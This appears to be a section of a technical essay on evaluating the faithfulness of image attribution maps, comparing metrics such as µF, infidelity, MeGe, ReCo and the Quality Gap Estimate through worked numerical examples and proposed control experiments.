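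### The size of the score drops and their pattern

Two faithfulness metrics can react differently to the same damage because one measures a pattern and the other an amount. Take an invented image with four patches and a "cat" score of 0.90. Removing the patches lowers the score by 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and these effects add up. The attribution map gives the patches 4, 3, 2 and 1. Now suppose that damage shrinks the score and every drop to a third, without changing the map:

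| Measure | Intact network | Damaged network |
|---|---|---|
| µF, removing one patch at a time | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Total of the four drops | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Total divided by the score for the whole image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Area under the deletion curve | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gap between this area and the reversed map's | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The correlation is unchanged, but the unnormalised total falls to a third of its original value. If the total is divided by the score for the whole image, it can stay the same too.

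Infidelity can rise or fall when the classifier gets worse. Suppose each attribution is 0.03 larger than the drop in the classifier's output it should match, which gives an infidelity of 0.0009. If the attributions and the drops both shrink to a third, each error becomes 0.01 and infidelity falls to 0.0001, which counts as an improvement. If the software then rescales the attributions to their original size, infidelity rises to about 0.04. MetaQuantus rescales all maps to a common size before scoring, although infidelity isn't among the ten metrics in its main comparison.

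The last row of the table is the Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) from *Evaluate with the Inverse*. It helps when damage changes the network's general confidence. Suppose the damaged network gives "cat" an extra 0.20 for every image, even a blank one. The area under the deletion curve rises to 0.30, the same as for the intact network, but the QGE stays at 0.10.

The gap should also be about zero for a map no better than average, which gives a fixed reference point for damaged networks. *Evaluate with the Inverse* confirmed this on a table with ten features by scoring all 3,628,800 orderings. But because the gap subtracts the reversed map's score, it ranked only about 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the original metric.

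### Testing the illustration against the published numbers

Fel and colleagues found that MeGe and ReCo both fell on the same ImageNet networks for which µF stayed flat. The damage must therefore have done more to the maps than weaken the networks' responses. Weaker responses alone would leave the order of the pixels in each map the same, so MeGe and ReCo would hardly change if they use rank correlation, apart from changes in which images count. If MeGe used a distance that depends on the size of the attributions, it would rise, because smaller maps would be closer together. The most likely reason µF stayed flat is that the new maps followed the damaged networks about as well as the old maps had followed the intact ones.

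The results of the MetaQuantus weight test don't fit simple shrinkage either. On ImageNet, µF got worse in 47% of cases and its score reaction was 0.55, about what random variation around an unchanged score would produce. On MNIST, with about five times as many test images, the score reaction was 0.90, so µF shifted there, though perhaps only slightly.

Uniform shrinkage would reduce the pixel-flipping area on nearly every image. The share of images whose score worsened would be close to 0 or 1, depending on which direction the software treats as worse, but the published shares are between 0.53 and 0.63.

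One reason may be that strong noise makes the weights larger. Hedström and colleagues multiply the weights by noise to maintain the network's variance. But noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 makes the average squared weight 1 + 2² = 5 times as large. Raw class scores could easily grow as a result, so the illustration shows how two metrics can diverge but doesn't describe what this noise did.

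### Scoring the old map on the damaged network

µF can also stay almost the same when the network starts to rely mainly on different patches. Suppose damage changes the four drops to 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.13, so that the least important patch becomes the most important. A new map of 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets a µF of 0.99, close to the score before the damage.

Scoring the old map against the damaged network would reveal the change. The map of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gets −0.99 on that network, but it would still get 0.997 in the earlier case, where the drops only shrank. Both sides of the dispute should accept this test, because a map of what one network relies on is a bad explanation of a network that relies on something else. The test would also separate a good metric from one that returns a constant. Neither Fel and colleagues nor Hedström and colleagues report such a test.

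The experimenter would need to know that the basis for the classifier's predictions had changed. Randomizing only the upper layers may not ensure this, since Binder and colleagues showed that much of the network's original processing can survive. Networks with planted faults would work well. An explanation map from a network that relies on the background should score badly when tested on a network that demonstrably relies on the animal, even if both are equally accurate.

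### Whether MeGe and ReCo add anything to accuracy

A metric that returned test accuracy would also fall as the classifier got worse. MeGe falls by different amounts for different explanation methods, so it does not measure accuracy alone, but it may still provide no useful information about a classifier beyond its accuracy.

A better control would compare groups of networks that are equally accurate but rely on different cues. Suppose the object's shape and the background are each enough to identify the label in every image. An experimenter can make a network rely on one cue by scrambling the other during training. In the first group, all five networks rely on the background. In the second, three rely on the background and two on the shape. All ten classify ordinary test images almost perfectly.

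If the distance between maps is 0.2 when two networks use the same cue and 0.8 when they use different cues, MeGe is 0.83 for the first group. In the second group, six of the ten pairs use different cues, so the average distance is 0.56 and MeGe is 0.64. Test accuracy could not produce this difference. But the second group isn't worse, and its two shape-based networks may even be using the better cue. MeGe would be measuring whether networks use the same cue, not whether the cue is good.

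ReCo has a related problem. If the experimenter adds a few images whose shape and background conflict, networks that rely on different cues will disagree about them, and their maps will be 0.8 apart. But on ordinary images, 60% of the agreeing pairs are also 0.8 apart, because both networks are right but use different cues. Under the usual definitions of the true positive and true negative rates, ReCo can then reach only about 0.40, even though every map is faithful.

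Matching groups of networks on test accuracy isn't quite enough, because MeGe and ReCo compare a network that trained on an image with one that did not. Two groups might both get 78% of new images right. If the first group has memorised its training images, exactly one network is right in 22% of pairs. If the second group also gets only 78% of its training images right, and its networks make mistakes independently, exactly one is right in 34% of pairs. The printed ReCo formula depends on this share, so the groups could get different scores even if their maps behaved the same way.

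This matters for the comparison between ResNet-18s and 1-Lipschitz networks, which is Fel and colleagues' closest thing to an accuracy-matched control. The paper doesn't give training accuracies, and small, constrained networks often memorise less. Less memorisation is unlikely to explain all of SmoothGrad's sixfold rise in ReCo, but it would be another difference besides the architecture.

Another control for ReCo takes less compute because it needs no new networks. The experimenter can shuffle which distances count as agreeing and which as disagreeing, then compute ReCo again. Any remaining score comes from the sizes of the two sets and from picking the best threshold. With the printed formula, that score could be large, because if the largest distance belongs to a disagreeing pair, that pair alone guarantees a ReCo about equal to the share of agreeing pairs.

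The most useful result would be that MeGe or ReCo predicts something ordinary test accuracy does not. An experimenter could take networks with the same test accuracy and check whether either metric predicts their accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds. MeGe might well fail, since five networks that rely on the same shortcut have similar explanation maps.

### Three choices in a faithfulness metric

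Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness metrics disagree because the requirement they share is incompletely specified. An explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but an attribution map doesn't state what it claims. It could be predicting how far the score changes when pixels change, or only ranking the pixels by importance. Each metric fills this gap through three components:

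| Component | µF | Area over the pixel-flipping curve | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons: which altered images to use | Random subsets of one size replaced | Highest-ranked regions replaced, in growing numbers | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution |
| Assessment: what to record for each | The score drop and the summed attribution | The score drop | The squared error of the predicted drop, counted as negative |
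| Aggregation: how to combine the results | Correlation | Average | Average |

µF tests whether the map's attribution values track the drops. The area over the curve uses only the order of the attributions, to choose which regions to remove. The two metrics therefore test different claims, and they can disagree without either being a poor measurement.

Shanklin and colleagues say that the explanation's purpose must justify the choice between such claims. Their main example is the letter that a US lender must send when it refuses credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the model's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a letter with two reasons would name the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either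 of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. Whether the letter explains the decision well depends partly on whether it is meant to divide responsibility among the factors or to help the applicant find what to correct.

The framework supports Fel and colleagues on the main point about degraded classifiers. The only information the assessment may take from the model is its scores for the original and altered images, and none of the three components includes the model's accuracy. This account of faithfulness therefore does not require the score to fall when the classifier makes more mistakes.

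The framework doesn't say how to compare scores between an intact and a damaged network, because it covers only one fixed model at a time. It treats a metric $F$ and a rewritten version as equivalent if

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=a_{x,s}\,F(e;x,s)+b_{x,s},\qquad a_{x,s}>0$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the image and $s$ the model's score. The constants $a$ and $b$ can differ between images and between models, since they don't affect how the metric ranks explanations of the same prediction. By this standard, the total of the drops and the total divided by the whole image's score are the same metric. In the four-patch example, one fell from 0.90 to 0.30 and the other stayed at 1.00. An experimenter therefore has to choose a scale as well as the three components before a flat or falling curve means anything. To find out whether the map still shows what the network uses, the divided total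 is the better choice, because it doesn't fall merely because the network has become less confident.
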